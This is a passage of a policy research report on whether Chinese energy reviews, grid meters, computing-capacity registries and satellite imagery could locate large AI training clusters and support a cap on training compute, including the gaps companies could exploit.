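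The accelerators in a training cluster exchange data constantly over a fast network, and a fault in one part can stall the whole job. They need steady power and heavy cooling, often with liquid. Moving 10,000 of them would mean rebuilding the network and cooling at a new site and losing weeks of work. A company could split a training run between sites, but each site would still need a large grid connection, and the data lines between them would also leave records.

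The chips are also much more expensive than mining machines. A mining machine that draws 3 kilowatts costs a few thousand dollars, while a single H100 costs tens of thousands, so few owners would put 10,000 H100s in a shed beside a dam.

For the same reason, higher electricity prices would do little to stop AI training. An H100 uses about 14,700 kilowatt-hours a year, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. The miners' surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour would add about 4,400 yuan, or a little over $600, to its yearly cost. That increase would hardly matter to an AI company, though it could ruin a miner.

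AI companies have one advantage over miners because their business is legal and normal. Running a data center full of bitcoin machines was illegal as soon as mining was banned. Under a cap, a hall of accelerators might be allowed, and officials would have to decide whether it was too large or used for the wrong kind of work. In the mining crackdown, officials often needed network evidence or an inspection just to identify the machines.

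Miners called themselves data centers to get cheap power, which put them on the lists that inspectors checked first. An AI company trying to evade a cap would instead want to avoid that label and stay off those lists, even if it lost the discount.

### Direct supply from wind and solar farms

More data centers will get some of their power without using the public grid. In a direct green power connection, a wind or solar farm supplies a customer over its own line. One solar farm in Zhongwei already supplies China Mobile this way. In May 2026, two government agencies allowed a single project to serve several customers and made computing facilities a priority, according to 陈.

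The NDRC and the National Energy Administration encouraged direct renewable-power connections for data centers in their June blueprint for 2026 to 2030, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026). In July they required, for the first time, that new data centers be planned together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

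The grid company should still be able to see most of these sites, because wind and solar output varies and a data center that runs all day usually needs grid power as well. The agencies' 2025 rules for projects with a single customer treat the power plant and the customer as one unit with a shared grid connection. They require meters inside the unit for generation, on-site consumption and storage, and forbid customers from bypassing them. The renewable source must supply at least 30% of the customer's electricity.

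The main grid meter would then understate a cluster's power use. If a 17 MW cluster took 30% of its power from its own wind farm, the grid would supply an average of about 12 MW, which would suggest 7,000 H100s instead of 10,000. An official would have to add the readings from the internal meters to get the right figure. If several customers shared a project, each would need its own meter.

Ownership of the wind farm also matters, because Shaanxi's monitoring guide counts energy that a company buys but not energy it produces itself. The data center would have to include the wind farm's electricity in its daily total only if a separate company owned the farm. A 10,000-card cluster uses about 18,000 tce a year, so generating 45% of its own power would bring its reported use just below the national threshold of 10,000 tce but leave it far above Shaanxi's threshold of 3,000 tce. A company that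 burned natural gas to generate its power would still have to report the gas.

The 2025 rules also allow projects with no grid connection. A cluster supplied this way would have no grid account, and unless it took part in online monitoring, its electricity use might not appear in any government database. But it would be hard to hide physically, because running a 17 MW cluster on solar power alone would require roughly 110 MW of panels, covering about two square kilometers, and enough batteries to last through the night. The project would also need an energy-conservation review, which applies to its energy use wherever the power comes from.

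## Automatic reporting of computing capacity to the ministries

In January 2026, MIIT ordered a national system that automatically collects data on computing resources. This is closer to a compute registry than energy files and electricity meters, which cover buildings and power. The notice, 关于全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作的通知, gives all 31 provincial-level regions and the country's "key computing companies" until the end of 2026 to join.

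### What MIIT ordered

Regions and companies join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform, a national website that monitors and sells computing capacity, according to 王 and 孙. MIIT also wants a way to check the data's quality. The stated aim is to help local governments and companies match supply with demand, not to limit computing.

MIIT's public account of the notice does not define "key computing company" or specify which fields companies must report and how often. How useful the system would be as a registry depends on these details, since a daily list of every accelerator and a quarterly total in PFLOPS could both count as automatic monitoring.

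Reported progress has been fast. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has been building the platform with industry since 2017, according to Sputnik's *中国算力平台:全国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). Ten regions had connected by August 2025, when the goal was to connect all 31 by 2028 (Zhu, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, 2025). All 31 had connected by September 12, 2026. The announcement covered provincial platforms and did not mention the key companies, so it is unclear whether MIIT is on course to meet its target for them.

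Even when a province is connected, some of its data centers may not be, because the provincial platform can pass on only what local operators send it. MIIT does not appear to have published the share of national capacity that reports automatically. The NDA's separate monitoring platform had connected only 59% of national capacity by the end of July.

Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026) reports that the MIIT platform has collected billions of monitoring records. Very different systems could produce that many. If 3,000 data centers each sent 100 readings an hour, they would produce 2.6 billion records in a year without identifying any chips. Hourly readings from two million accelerators would pass a billion in three weeks.

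### Registration and the 2025 census

Earlier surveys show more clearly what officials ask for. The platform already has a "computing power registration system", and in 2024 MIIT told local officials to have data centers fill it in. In Shanghai, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) requires companies to register each center above 100 standard racks individually and update its figures.

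That threshold, about 180 H100s, is roughly a third of the one for the energy-conservation review. A 10,000-card cluster, which needs as much power as 5,600 standard racks, would be 56 times the threshold. However, the instructions specify no penalty for failing to register and do not list the figures that companies must update.

A second survey, in April 2025, asked for more. The NDRC, MIIT and the NDA jointly ordered a national census of computing facilities, which Shanghai carried out under *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). It covered facilities that companies had built, were building or planned to build. For each one, the company had to report:

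- basic details, investment, construction and operation
- computing resources and total capacity
- the number of chips and the share made in China
- standard racks and how many of them held equipment
- design PUE and the share of renewable electricity

If other provinces followed the same national instructions, the three agencies should have a chip count for each large facility in China as of March 31, 2025. The energy files do not include this figure.

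The census made companies primarily responsible for their answers and generally barred them from changing the data later. The Shanghai commission promised to trace errors and hold companies to account, but it gave them only five days, from April 17 to 22, to return two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. A company with several sites would probably have copied the numbers from its purchasing records, and officials would have had to check them afterward. The notice does not provide for site visits.

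A census also goes out of date quickly. Even a perfect count from March 2025 would have missed at least 70% of the capacity in place by September 2026. Automatic monitoring would fix this if it collected the same fields as the census, but it could also collect less detail so that reporting is faster.

### Capacity that companies offer for sale

MIIT is building a separate system to help customers find computing power and move work between suppliers. The ministry's interconnection action plan calls for identifiers that encode each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications, all of which a regulator would want in a registry.

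Operators can also get identifiers for virtual machines, containers (isolated packages of software) and programming interfaces, so several identifiers could refer to the same group of accelerators. Because the identifiers do not correspond to individual chips, adding them up would not give a count of the hardware.

A growing number of regional and industry nodes operate below the national node that issues the codes. Regional nodes register identifiers, direct work to available machines and monitor data, while industry nodes mainly provide market services, according to 李 (2026). CCTV reported that MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by the end of June 2026. The ministry wants to link the "public" computing resources of the country's leading suppliers by the end of the year, and nearly all public computing by 2028.

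The plan does not define "public". The term seems to cover any capacity that outside customers can use, whoever owns it, since leading companies are expected to contribute under the plan. Public capacity is probably a small part of China's total. 李 reports that public AI computing services had supplied 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025. If all of those hours fell within one year, they would equal about 160,000 accelerators running nonstop. China's total capacity at the time was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

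In June 2026, for example, Shanghai's data bureau and MIIT's local communications administration invited companies to become "computing ecosystem partners" in *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*. Companies could apply as suppliers, users or platform builders. Suppliers had to promise to connect their resources, report the type and amount, and provide stable service to local users, normally for at least a year.

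In return, the city offered introductions to customers, recommendations and possible subsidies. A company that didn't apply would lose only these benefits. The reporting duties bind only companies that choose to apply, and an AI company that uses all its own accelerators has little reason to do so. Subsidies also give suppliers a reason to overstate their capacity.

Once a company joins such a platform, officials can learn a great deal about its chips and customers. In November 2025, Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, published technical rules for its computing platform (*厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*). Operators must report every day. They give each accelerator's ID, brand, model and stated computing power, and identify the server that holds it. They also name each company that rents capacity, give its official registration number and industry, and report its use of Chinese and Nvidia chips separately.

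The operator sends hourly readings of how heavily each renter uses the processors, memory, storage and network. An inspector would notice a customer that kept thousands of accelerators busy day and night for weeks, and would know its name, which a landlord's electricity meter does not record. Because a company has the same registration number everywhere in China, officials could also add up its rentals across cities if other platforms collected the same data.

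Xiamen's rules allow only "public" as the resource type, so they don't appear to cover a company's private cluster. But they show that Chinese officials already have a workable format for a chip-level registry that includes users' names.

### Statistics for planning

Officials can also require answers through statistical surveys. The NDA's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for its national survey of data resources, quotes China's Statistics Law, under which organizations may not refuse to answer and must answer truthfully, completely and on time. But the law also bars anyone from disclosing information that identifies a respondent or using it for anything other than statistics.

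Information collected on these terms could help officials plan power lines or estimate national capacity. But they could not lawfully use one company's answer to order that company to switch off accelerators, unless the law changed or they got the same information another way.

It is unclear whether the same restriction applies to MIIT's automatic monitoring. Sputnik lists industry regulation among the platform's uses, along with policymaking and innovation, which suggests MIIT does not regard the data as purely statistical. The 2025 census had its own confidentiality rule, which barred companies from leaking or selling the data, but Shanghai's notice described the census's purpose as planning and matching supply with demand. If Beijing wanted to use reported data to enforce a cap, it would be safer to first issue a new reporting order that named enforcement as a purpose.

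### Whether a private training cluster has to appear

Suppose an AI company builds its own data center, fills it with 10,000 H100s and rents none of them out. The available rules suggest this coverage:

| System | Basis for reporting | Would it include the cluster? | Chip information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform registration | Official instruction, above 100 standard racks | Probably | Unclear |
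| 2025 national census | Official instruction, once | Probably, if it existed or the company had planned it by March 2025 | Number and domestic share |
| Automatic monitoring from 2026 | Official instruction to regions and key companies | Only if the province collects its data or the company is "key" | Unclear |
| Interconnection identifiers | Offering public capacity | No | Type and specifications |
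| Shanghai's supplier program | Voluntary application | No | Type and amount |
| Xiamen's platform | Connecting a public resource pool | No | Every card, with brand and model |

The most detailed reporting therefore covers capacity that companies choose to sell, while broader, less detailed surveys cover private clusters. A cap on training would need more detail on private clusters than on capacity for sale.

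The broader surveys do not exempt private clusters. Shanghai addressed its census to telecom operators, computing infrastructure companies, cloud companies "and others". It defined the facilities by function and location, not by whether they served the public. Officials know about some private sites even without the surveys, since Shanghai's energy inspection list names a Tencent AI computing center.

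Chips in leased data centers are harder to count. If an AI company puts its accelerators in someone else's data center, the landlord would probably answer the survey. The landlord would know how many racks and how much power it had leased out, but might have to ask the tenant for the number of chips. The tenant might refuse, or might report the same chips itself. Shanghai's notice does not explain who should answer in this case, so the same chips could be counted twice or not at all.

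The census also covers only general-purpose computing and AI computing, while China usually treats supercomputing as a third category. If an operator classed a mixed scientific machine as a supercomputer, the machine's accelerators might not be counted, even if they could train large models.

The simplest fix would be to require anyone who owns or controls more than a certain number of accelerators to report them, whether or not they are for rent. MIIT could achieve part of this by defining "key computing companies" to include the large AI developers and requiring data on all their machines instead of just their cloud services.

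### Overlap between MIIT and the NDA

Companies may have to give similar information to several systems. Shanghai's data centers had to update their platform registration in January 2025 and complete the joint census in April. A company that then joined the city's supplier program would have to file more reports. The program serves two platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling computing in Shanghai and another for interconnection across the Yangtze River Delta.

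Part of the overlap is within MIIT, which is building both the China Computing Power Platform and the interconnection nodes. Other local platforms come under different agencies. Chongqing's energy and computing plan, for instance, assigns the big-data bureau and the local development and reform commission to link the city's scheduling platform with others. CAICT complained in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) that telecom operators, local governments and competing national projects had created separate networks, some divided by industry and others by region. CAICT helps run MIIT's systems and favors the ministry's approach to connecting them, so it is not a neutral source on this issue.

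The evidence of open rivalry is weaker. MIIT and the NDA ran the 2025 census together with the NDRC, and their local counterparts in Shanghai issued the supplier call jointly, so the agencies can evidently agree on a single form when they want to. They still run separate platforms, but this looks more like bureaucratic duplication, with each agency wanting its own data and its own role in the market.

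The same operators probably supply much of the data to both systems, which would explain why the two agencies' national totals are so close. Both totals could therefore contain the same mistakes. Independent counts could be more useful for a registry, since a cluster missing from one might appear in the other.

### Reported capacity and counted hardware

All of these systems depend mainly on data reported by operators. Automatic reporting removes some typing errors and delays, but operators still control the software that sends the data, whereas they do not control the grid company's meter.

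Xiamen's rules require reports to be encrypted and digitally signed. The signature lets the platform confirm who sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but neither measure can show that a card exists. The rules require an ID for each card but do not specify the manufacturer's serial number, and the examples look like software-generated codes. An operator could omit or invent a server and still send a valid report.

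If a card's maker gives a range for its performance, Xiamen's operators must report the top of the range. The rules do not state whether the number refers to 16-bit or 8-bit calculations, and using 8-bit would double the figure for an H100. MIIT was still consulting in October 2025 on a plan to write or revise more than 50 computing standards by 2027, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025). Until common definitions are in use, a count by chip model is safer than a total in PFLOPS.

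The term "usage" can also be misleading. Xiamen's overall GPU usage rate measures the share of capacity that operators have rented out, so it would be 50% even if customers leased half the accelerators and left them idle. The separate hourly readings for each customer are much better evidence that the machines are running workloads.

Better reporting can also distort the national trend. CCTV reported that China's AI capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 EFLOPS. That rate implies a starting point of 788 EFLOPS, the figure MIIT published in 2025 and Zhu cites, so the ministry does not seem to have revised it. The first ten provinces connected to the platform only after the 2025 figure. If those connections revealed machines that companies had not reported, some of the apparent growth came from better counting. New construction probably explains most of the increase, but outsiders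 can't separate it from better counting unless MIIT publishes how many existing sites it added each year.

An actual count would require someone other than the operator to compare the reported cards with those in the building. Inspectors could choose servers at random, read the serial numbers and check them against purchase records. MIIT's promised data-quality checks might include this, but MIIT has not mentioned inspections in its public description of them. For now, the ministries are better placed to know how much computing power companies report than how many accelerators those companies have.

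## Combining the records to locate a training cluster

No single Chinese record gives a training cluster's location, the number of its accelerators and the name of the company using them. An official could work out most of this by combining several records. Suppose a data center operator builds a site in the Horinger zone and rents all of it to an AI company, which installs its own accelerators. The site draws an average of 50 MW, with 30 MW in the first phase and 20 MW in the second. At a PUE of 1.2, that is enough power for about 30,000 H100s.

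### Following a 50 MW site through six records

The operator sets up a local subsidiary to own the site and files the project on the approval platform, which assigns it a project code. The filing lists the subsidiary's name and registration number, the location and the planned investment, but not the AI company. The second phase may have its own code, and the subsidiary's name may not indicate its parent. An official could trace the parent through the national company register, but the market regulator runs that register, while development and reform commissions hold the filings.

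The energy-conservation review adds the planned load. The two phases would use about 32,000 and 21,500 tce a year, so the regional commission in Hohhot would review both. The project code links each review to its filing, but someone still has to notice that the two reviews describe one campus. Zhejiang's draft rules would make this harder, because a city would review each phase there, while the province would review a single project of the same total size.

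Inner Mongolia Power Group, the regional grid company, holds the grid application. The application shows which substation will supply the site and how much capacity the subsidiary wants. The subsidiary would probably request one high-voltage connection for both phases, so one application would correspond to two energy reviews. If the grid company does not record project codes, the official has to match names and addresses. This can go wrong in a new zone where plots have no street numbers, or where an industrial park applies for power on its tenants' behalf.

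A year after the first phase opens, its meter shows an average load of 27 MW, 90% of what was planned, so the buildings are nearly full. The national online monitoring platform records electricity use by company, so if the subsidiary also runs a site in another city, the official would need the grid company's readings for each account.

An energy inspection by the region's industry department separates the power used by the computing equipment from the power used for cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, the equipment uses 22.5 of the 27 MW. The inspection list may give the site's trade name instead of the subsidiary's legal name, or list each building separately, as Shanghai's does for some sites.

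The capacity report to MIIT is the only one of the six records that might include the number of chips. If the tenant reports 11,500 accelerators, dividing 22.5 MW among them gives 1.96 kW each. That is about what an Nvidia B200 needs with its share of the server and network, so the report is plausible. If the tenant reported only 5,000, each would have 4.5 kW, and the official would ask whether ordinary servers filled the rest of the hall or the tenant had left out most of its chips. If the landlord filled in the report, it might include only the number of racks, which would make this check impossible.

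Comparisons like this are the main benefit of combining the records. To hide accelerators, a company would have to give consistent false figures to several offices, and it would still not control the grid company's meter.

The official can best match records by company registration numbers and map coordinates. Registration numbers work across provinces but identify the wrong company when a subsidiary or landlord holds the account. Coordinates stay the same when a building changes owners, and the online monitoring system already collects them, though only for each company rather than each building. If the commissions, grid companies and MIIT all recorded coordinates for every building, that would solve most of the problems with names and phases.

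The agencies would also have to share their files. The NDRC could get the energy reviews from its local counterparts, but it would need the inspection records and capacity reports from MIIT, the readings from the grid company and the company register from the market regulator. The obvious way to arrange this would be a joint order, as in the bitcoin crackdown and the 2025 computing census.

Even if the records match perfectly, they might identify only the data center's landlord. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. The permits and electricity bills for the country's largest tenant are therefore almost always in another company's name. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organizations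 with a stake in China's AI data center construction, when a government-affiliated institute counted just over 250 such centers built or announced. To find the user, officials would need leases or a reporting rule that applied to tenants.

Officials would also have to match the records often. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, so an official who combined the records once a year could miss the entire construction of a 50 MW site.

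### Telling an AI site from an ordinary data center

The official also has to rule out ordinary data centers, which can draw as much power. Five features help distinguish a training cluster, but Chinese records cover some of them better than others.

| Feature | At a training site | Where Chinese records include it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | Often more than ten times the industry average | Some energy reviews and siting lists | Good, if the record counts physical racks |
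| Liquid cooling | Common with the newest chips | Cooling plant in energy reviews | Moderate, since some AI servers use air |
| Equipment list | Accelerator models and numbers | Some approvals, equipment ledgers and acceptance reports | Very good after an inspection, weak for plans |
| Network design | Fast links among thousands of accelerators | Rarely in energy files; sometimes in tenders | Good, but hard to obtain |
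| Load pattern | High and steady for weeks | 15-minute readings at monitored companies | Weak by itself |

Power per rack is the easiest figure to use. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei AI system that connects 384 accelerators across 16 racks. At about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, each rack would average 36 kilowatts, or 14 times the 2.5 kilowatts of a standard rack.

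But converting to standard racks hides the difference. The 50 MW site has about 42 MW of computing equipment, which its owner could report as 16,700 standard racks whether the halls held 16,700 lightly loaded racks or 1,160 dense ones. A regulator looking for AI would also need the number of physical racks.

A building's cooling equipment can reveal its power density from outside. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine a Huawei campus. It has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, which might be hard to tell apart in a building permit. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so Cottier and Bye judged that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips. An energy-review file that listed each building's cooling plant would allow the same comparison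 without satellite images.

Whether a site uses liquid cooling is less important. Scher and Thiergart note that some H100s are air-cooled, and they expect a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Liquid cooling is a reason to look more closely at a site, but a site without it could still house a training cluster.

Network design comes closest to showing what a cluster can do. The same accelerators can serve a finished model in small groups or train a new one together, but training needs much faster links between the groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to enforce a limit on training. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within each group of 128 chips but restrict links between groups so tightly that large training runs became impractical, while the chips could still answer users' text queries efficiently.

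Energy files would list network equipment mainly as an electrical load, so an official would have to look for purchases of it in tenders or suppliers' sales records. The purchases would be large. Huawei's 384-chip system uses 6,912 optical modules, the small devices that send data over fiber. Filling the 50 MW site would take about 72 of these systems, with half a million modules in total.

Load patterns are the weakest evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that telecom exchanges, cold stores, paper mills, smelters and chip factories also draw steady power around the clock. Scher and Thiergart think a workload would be hard to identify from power readings if a state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can see the code for a while, because inspectors could then learn the power pattern of each kind of work, but no Chinese energy rule provides for that access.

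### What Bloomberg found in public filings

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* combined only some of these records (investment approvals, tender documents and company filings) to trace plans for about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which US rules barred companies from selling to China without a license.

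Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data center projects in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Operators planned to put about 70% of the 115,000 Nvidia chips, about 80,500, in a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. A reporter who visited the site confirmed that construction was under way.

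The server and chip counts are consistent with eight chips per server. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives Bloomberg's estimate of more than 14,000 servers, and 115,000 chips would need 14,375 servers at that ratio. The company Nyocor planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers and 2,000 H100s.

The number of separate sites is less clear. Tom's Hardware describes the Yiwu compound as one state-owned data center, but Bloomberg asked eight data center operators in Yiwu for interviews. If several of them share the compound, some of the 39 projects are parts of one site, and counting approvals would overestimate the number of places to inspect.

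Tom's Hardware cites government statements that Xinjiang had already built a center with 24,000 PFLOPS, "equivalent to around 12,000" H100s. That conversion is correct for 8-bit calculations. If the government used 16-bit calculations, as the NDA does for its national total, the same figure would mean about 24,000 H100s.

The most useful finding for a registry is that developers named their chips, which the energy-review rules do not require. The developers could not legally buy these chips from Nvidia, but they evidently saw little risk in telling Chinese officials about them.

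Approvals record only what developers intend to build. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had obtained or could obtain 115,000 banned chips. It found no explanation in the documents of where the chips would come from, and the companies and officials it contacted would not provide one. A developer might also name a sought-after chip to attract investors and then install something else.

Two former senior officials in the Biden administration estimated that China had only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a higher estimate from the think tank CNAS, that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. The CNAS estimate makes it more plausible that a buyer could have found 80,500 chips, but it is not evidence that any of them reached Yiwu.

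Chinese officials could check much of this from electricity meter readings. A compound with 80,500 H100s would draw about 135 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and use roughly 146,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. If the Yiwu account showed only 10 MW, most of the planned chips would be missing or switched off. Inspectors would still have to go inside to identify the chips if it showed 135 MW.

### What satellite images add

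Epoch AI has combined images with documents at a few sites. Its *Huawei Horinger* follows that campus building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Three were running by August 2026, with an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment. The researchers looked for moving fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and parked cars to judge whether a building was in use.

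For a fourth building, Epoch AI matched images with a government record, as an official would. Images from August 2026 showed very little construction activity, and around September 23 a local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" for the building. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and estimated that the building would open in December.

Cottier and Bye estimated from the size, type and number of cooling units that the four buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI multiplies its estimates by the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area, about 76%. Cottier and Bye then inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened.

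For the three buildings in use, this gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because outsiders lack meter readings, which would remove most of the uncertainty about power, and Huawei's sales records, which could settle the chip models.

The cooling method has done well where Epoch AI could test it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values, after some tuning on the same data. But the estimates can be far off when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

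Two other Chinese sites show why the chip model matters. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site has 169 MW of computing equipment, almost the same as Horinger, but computing power equal to only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of an H100's computing power. The hypothetical 50 MW site would equal about 7,900 H100s if it had the same ratio of power to computing as Zhangbei, and about 48,000 if it were full of B200s.

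Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the other, larger site at 221 MW and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. VNET, the operator, has described the campus as built for large language models. Satellite images and grid company records don't show leases, however, and Epoch AI marks ByteDance as only the "speculative" owner and user of the chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database had 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Those three, Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab, together have the computing power of about 236,000 H100s, or 9% of the national total that MIIT announced for September. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs more broadly and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or exceed Horinger: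 Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu.

Everlyn and colleagues cover far more sites with a commercial dataset from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm tracks over 1,000 facilities in China with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity and tries to identify the tenant in each building. That capacity is about 70% of the 34 gigawatts implied by the official rack count, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Guangdong and Jiangsu alone have nearly 600 data centers, so a national list of about 1,000 must leave out many smaller ones. Outsiders can find many of the big buildings, but Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

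### The official count of 42 clusters

The NDA counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025. 陈 attributes the same number to the National Energy Administration, so the two agencies probably relied on one source. By mid-2026 the count had reached 52, which suggests that someone updates it.

To get this number, someone had to check whether individual clusters had 10,000 cards, because it can't be derived from electricity bills or a national total in PFLOPS. A list with at least 42 entries therefore probably exists, and it would be a good start for a registry of the largest sites.

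The list may not be in one place. If each province reported only its total to Beijing, the provinces would still hold the names. Officials may also have copied the card counts from companies' announcements without checking them. The NDA's summary does not show whether either happened.

The count also depends on what officials consider one cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings with a shared operator or chip owner into one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, even if no network connects them. If the 50 MW site at Horinger were filled with H100s, it would have about 18,000 in its first phase and 12,000 in its second, and the two phases could count as one cluster or two.

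A count of cards doesn't measure their computing power. A company with 10,000 H20s would qualify with the computing power of 1,500 H100s, while a company with 9,000 B200s, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, would not. A cap on training would need a threshold in computing power, so officials would have to know the model of each chip as well as the number of chips.

Even a complete list of these clusters could leave out much of the hardware. At the minimum size, 42 clusters would hold 420,000 cards. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to about 4.4 million accelerators that Chinese companies made or legally imported, not counting any smuggled ones. Clusters are often larger than the minimum (Horinger has an estimated 113,000 cards), so their share of the total is probably well above a tenth, but we can't tell from the count how far above.

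It is still a better guide to AI than older official counts of buildings. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers. Most of the 633 sites would have been irrelevant to a cap on training.

ChinaTalk's median estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic chips also provide a check on the NDA's total. They add up to the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s inside China, close to the 1.6 million implied by the NDA's figure for the end of 2025. The agreement could be a coincidence, because ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips alone is 193,500 to 1.35 million.

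### How much weight to give energy and facility records

Research on verifying AI agreements generally treats buildings and electricity as useful but secondary evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks for a government: preventing rule violations on monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. China's energy and facility records help mainly with the third.

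Koopmanschap and Barten also expect this part to fail first. If a cap applied to smaller amounts of computing, inspectors would have to find smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings. Tracking chips from the factory and monitoring them at known sites would still work, because both methods deal with individual chips.

The hypothetical site is 50 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten think most facilities down to about 10 MW are detectable if their owners aren't hiding them. But they cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes this one. They also warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed the four below it.

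Power monitoring needs help from the utility. Beijing can get that help because the state owns the grid companies. Another government checking China's compliance with a treaty would have to rely on readings that Beijing chose to share, and Beijing would be reluctant to share them.

This is one reason Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, do not make facility records one of their six main methods. They want methods that work even against a state determined to cheat:

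- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure the chips' power use and other physical signals
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Satellite images and open-source information are "less robust" supplements in this scheme. Chinese energy files would probably belong in the same category if a foreign government had to rely on them.

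Baker and colleagues would put power sensors inside the data center, protect them from tampering and compare their readings with the work the operator had declared. Trusted computers would rerun some of that work to check the declaration. A grid meter measures power for a whole building, and nobody compares its readings with a declared training run. It can help show that a site exists and is busy, while the sensors are meant to help show what the site is doing.

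Scher and Thiergart make the most direct case for tracking chips instead of data centers. The small sites they worry about, with 5,000 H100s each, would need only about 6 MW. The computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the computing power that fills a 50 MW site today would need about 20 MW in two years. A limit set in megawatts would have to keep falling to allow only the same amount of computing.

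They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. Inspectors who visited every large data center would enter many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks, and would still have to count the chips in the others.

Scher and Thiergart's argument for counting chips at the few factories that make them is weaker for China. Beijing could count Huawei's chips as they left the factory, but smugglers would try to keep theirs off any list. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled chips account for about a quarter of the AI computing power inside the country. Smuggled chips still need electricity and cooling, so investigators could find a large cluster of them by searching energy records, even if no factory or customs office had counted the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, though they expect the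 chip records to be more reliable.

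## Small, exempt and mislabeled clusters

Officials can combine records only for clusters that have them, and some sites are too small for an energy-conservation review or exempt regardless of size. Others may be on file as a factory or an ordinary data center. How much a missing site matters depends on how much AI training it could do.

### How much training fits under each threshold

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of calculations, or operations, it takes. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table applies this figure to the thresholds in the review rules, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and a PUE of 1.2.

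| Planned energy per year | Average power | H100s | Operations in 90 days | Operations with B200s | What changes at this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tce | 0.93 MW | 550 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Individual review starts |
| 5,000 tce | 4.6 MW | 2,800 | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | In Inner Mongolia, prefectures take over from counties |
| 10,000 tce | 9.3 MW | 5,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | In Inner Mongolia, the region takes over from prefectures |
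| 50,000 tce | 46 MW | 28,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Under Zhejiang's draft, the province takes over from cities |
| 500,000 tce | 190 MW | 113,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | The NDRC takes over, if data centers are a key field |

The last row uses the conversion that counts power-station fuel, as Inner Mongolia does when it decides whether a project goes to the NDRC.

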